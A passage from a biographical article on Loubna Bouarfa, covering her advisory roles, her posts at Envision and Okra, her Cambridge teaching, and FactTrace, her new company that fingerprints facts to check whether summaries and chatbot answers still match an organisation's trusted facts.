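The group's last document dealt with a problem that Bouarfa had often raised. DIGITALEUROPE's *High-Level Expert Group points to lack of skills, data and infrastructure* (2020) reports that the group named shortages of skills, shared data and digital infrastructure as the main obstacles to AI in health care and the other two sectors, and found that Europeans were already well protected from harm and discrimination. DIGITALEUROPE is a trade association for technology companies and had its own seat in the group, so it had reason to stress conclusions that favoured investment over new rules.

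Bouarfa has also advised the United Nations. The Oxford Internet Institute says she worked towards guidelines on how small and medium-sized businesses in developing countries can use AI. Arctic15 says she advised UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, as well. Neither source gives dates or names a published document, so the extent of this work is hard to assess.

### Envision, Cambridge and Oxford

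Bouarfa took an executive post at Envision after the sale. In a press release of 15 June, Envision Pharma Group (2023) called her Head of AI & Innovative Platforms. It also announced that Yahya Anvar, who had led Okra's data science team since 2019, had been promoted to Chief of AI Science & Insights, a role covering the whole of Envision.

Bouarfa next became chair of the AI Innovation Board. According to her Friends of Europe profile, updated after the sale, Okra was becoming a "horizontal function", meaning a team that serves every part of Envision, and she would concentrate on Envision's AI strategy and on promoting the company as a leader in the field. This suggests she moved away from daily management, though Envision's press release and the public profiles do not describe the board's powers or how much time the role took.

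The date she became chair is uncertain, but it was probably between June 2023 and some point in 2024. The Swiss Economic Forum calls her chair in an undated profile. Arctic15 and The Org also call her chair, and both mention her teaching at Cambridge in 2024, so their profiles date from that year or later.

The Org lists her as Lecturer in Applied AI and Entrepreneurship at the University of Cambridge from April 2024. Arctic15 says only that she "delivers lectures" on the subject in partnership with the university. A lecturer can be a full member of the academic staff or a practitioner who gives a few classes, and Arctic15's wording suggests the second. The teaching is plausible, but neither source comes from the university or names a department or course, so its scale is unknown.

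Her seat on the advisory board of the Oxford Internet Institute, which studies the social effects of digital technology, is better documented because it appears on the institute's own website. She joined in October 2022, four months before the sale. The institute lists no end date, but it still lists her as Okra's chief executive, a position she no longer holds, so its entry is weak evidence that she is still on the board. Gresham College's undated profile also still describes her as running Okra.

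### FactTrace and her present role

The most recent dated account of her work is Quested (2026), *FactTrace emerges from stealth as Loubna Bouarfa fights misinformation*, from 3 January 2026. Quested reports that she had launched a new company, FactTrace, at the Maxwell Centre in Cambridge. She told Quested that after the sale she "stayed on for a bit to integrate the team" and then took time to step back. After leaving Okra, she began building FactTrace inside her own incubator, Cervox.ai.

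Quested does not mention the Envision chair. Okra was part of Envision by then, so leaving one may have meant leaving both, but she could also have given up her daily job and stayed on as chair. The profiles that describe her as chair do not mention FactTrace and are probably older. Her role at FactTrace is therefore the best-supported current one, and whether she still holds a position at Envision is unconfirmed.

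With the new company, Bouarfa returns to the subject of her master's project, video fingerprinting. A video fingerprint stays recognisable when the picture is noisy or compressed, and FactTrace is meant to keep a fact's meaning recognisable when someone rewords it. An organisation chooses the facts it stands behind, which the company calls a "truth corpus", and the software gives each one a digital fingerprint. It then checks whether summaries, news reports and chatbot answers still match those fingerprints. Bouarfa's examples include election information, forensic evidence and official reports written with AI.

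Meaning is harder to fingerprint than video because a small change in wording can reverse a fact. "Polling stations close at ten in the evening" and "voting ends at 10 pm" should match, although they share few words. If "ten" becomes "nine" in the first sentence, the software has to reject it, although the wording is almost identical. A system tuned to allow rewording may miss such changes, and a stricter one would flag harmless paraphrases. Quested reports no error rates for either mistake.

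Even a perfect match would show only that a text agrees with the organisation's own version. If a ministry enters a wrong figure, the software will approve any text that copies it accurately. Bouarfa speaks of organisations checking content against "their own trusted facts", which is consistent with this limit. FactTrace is therefore better suited to protecting official information from distortion than to settling disputes about what is true.

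In January 2026 the company was in early discussions, mainly with governments and public institutions. Bouarfa was funding it through Cervox.ai and did not plan to raise outside money until the first institutions had clearly begun to adopt it.
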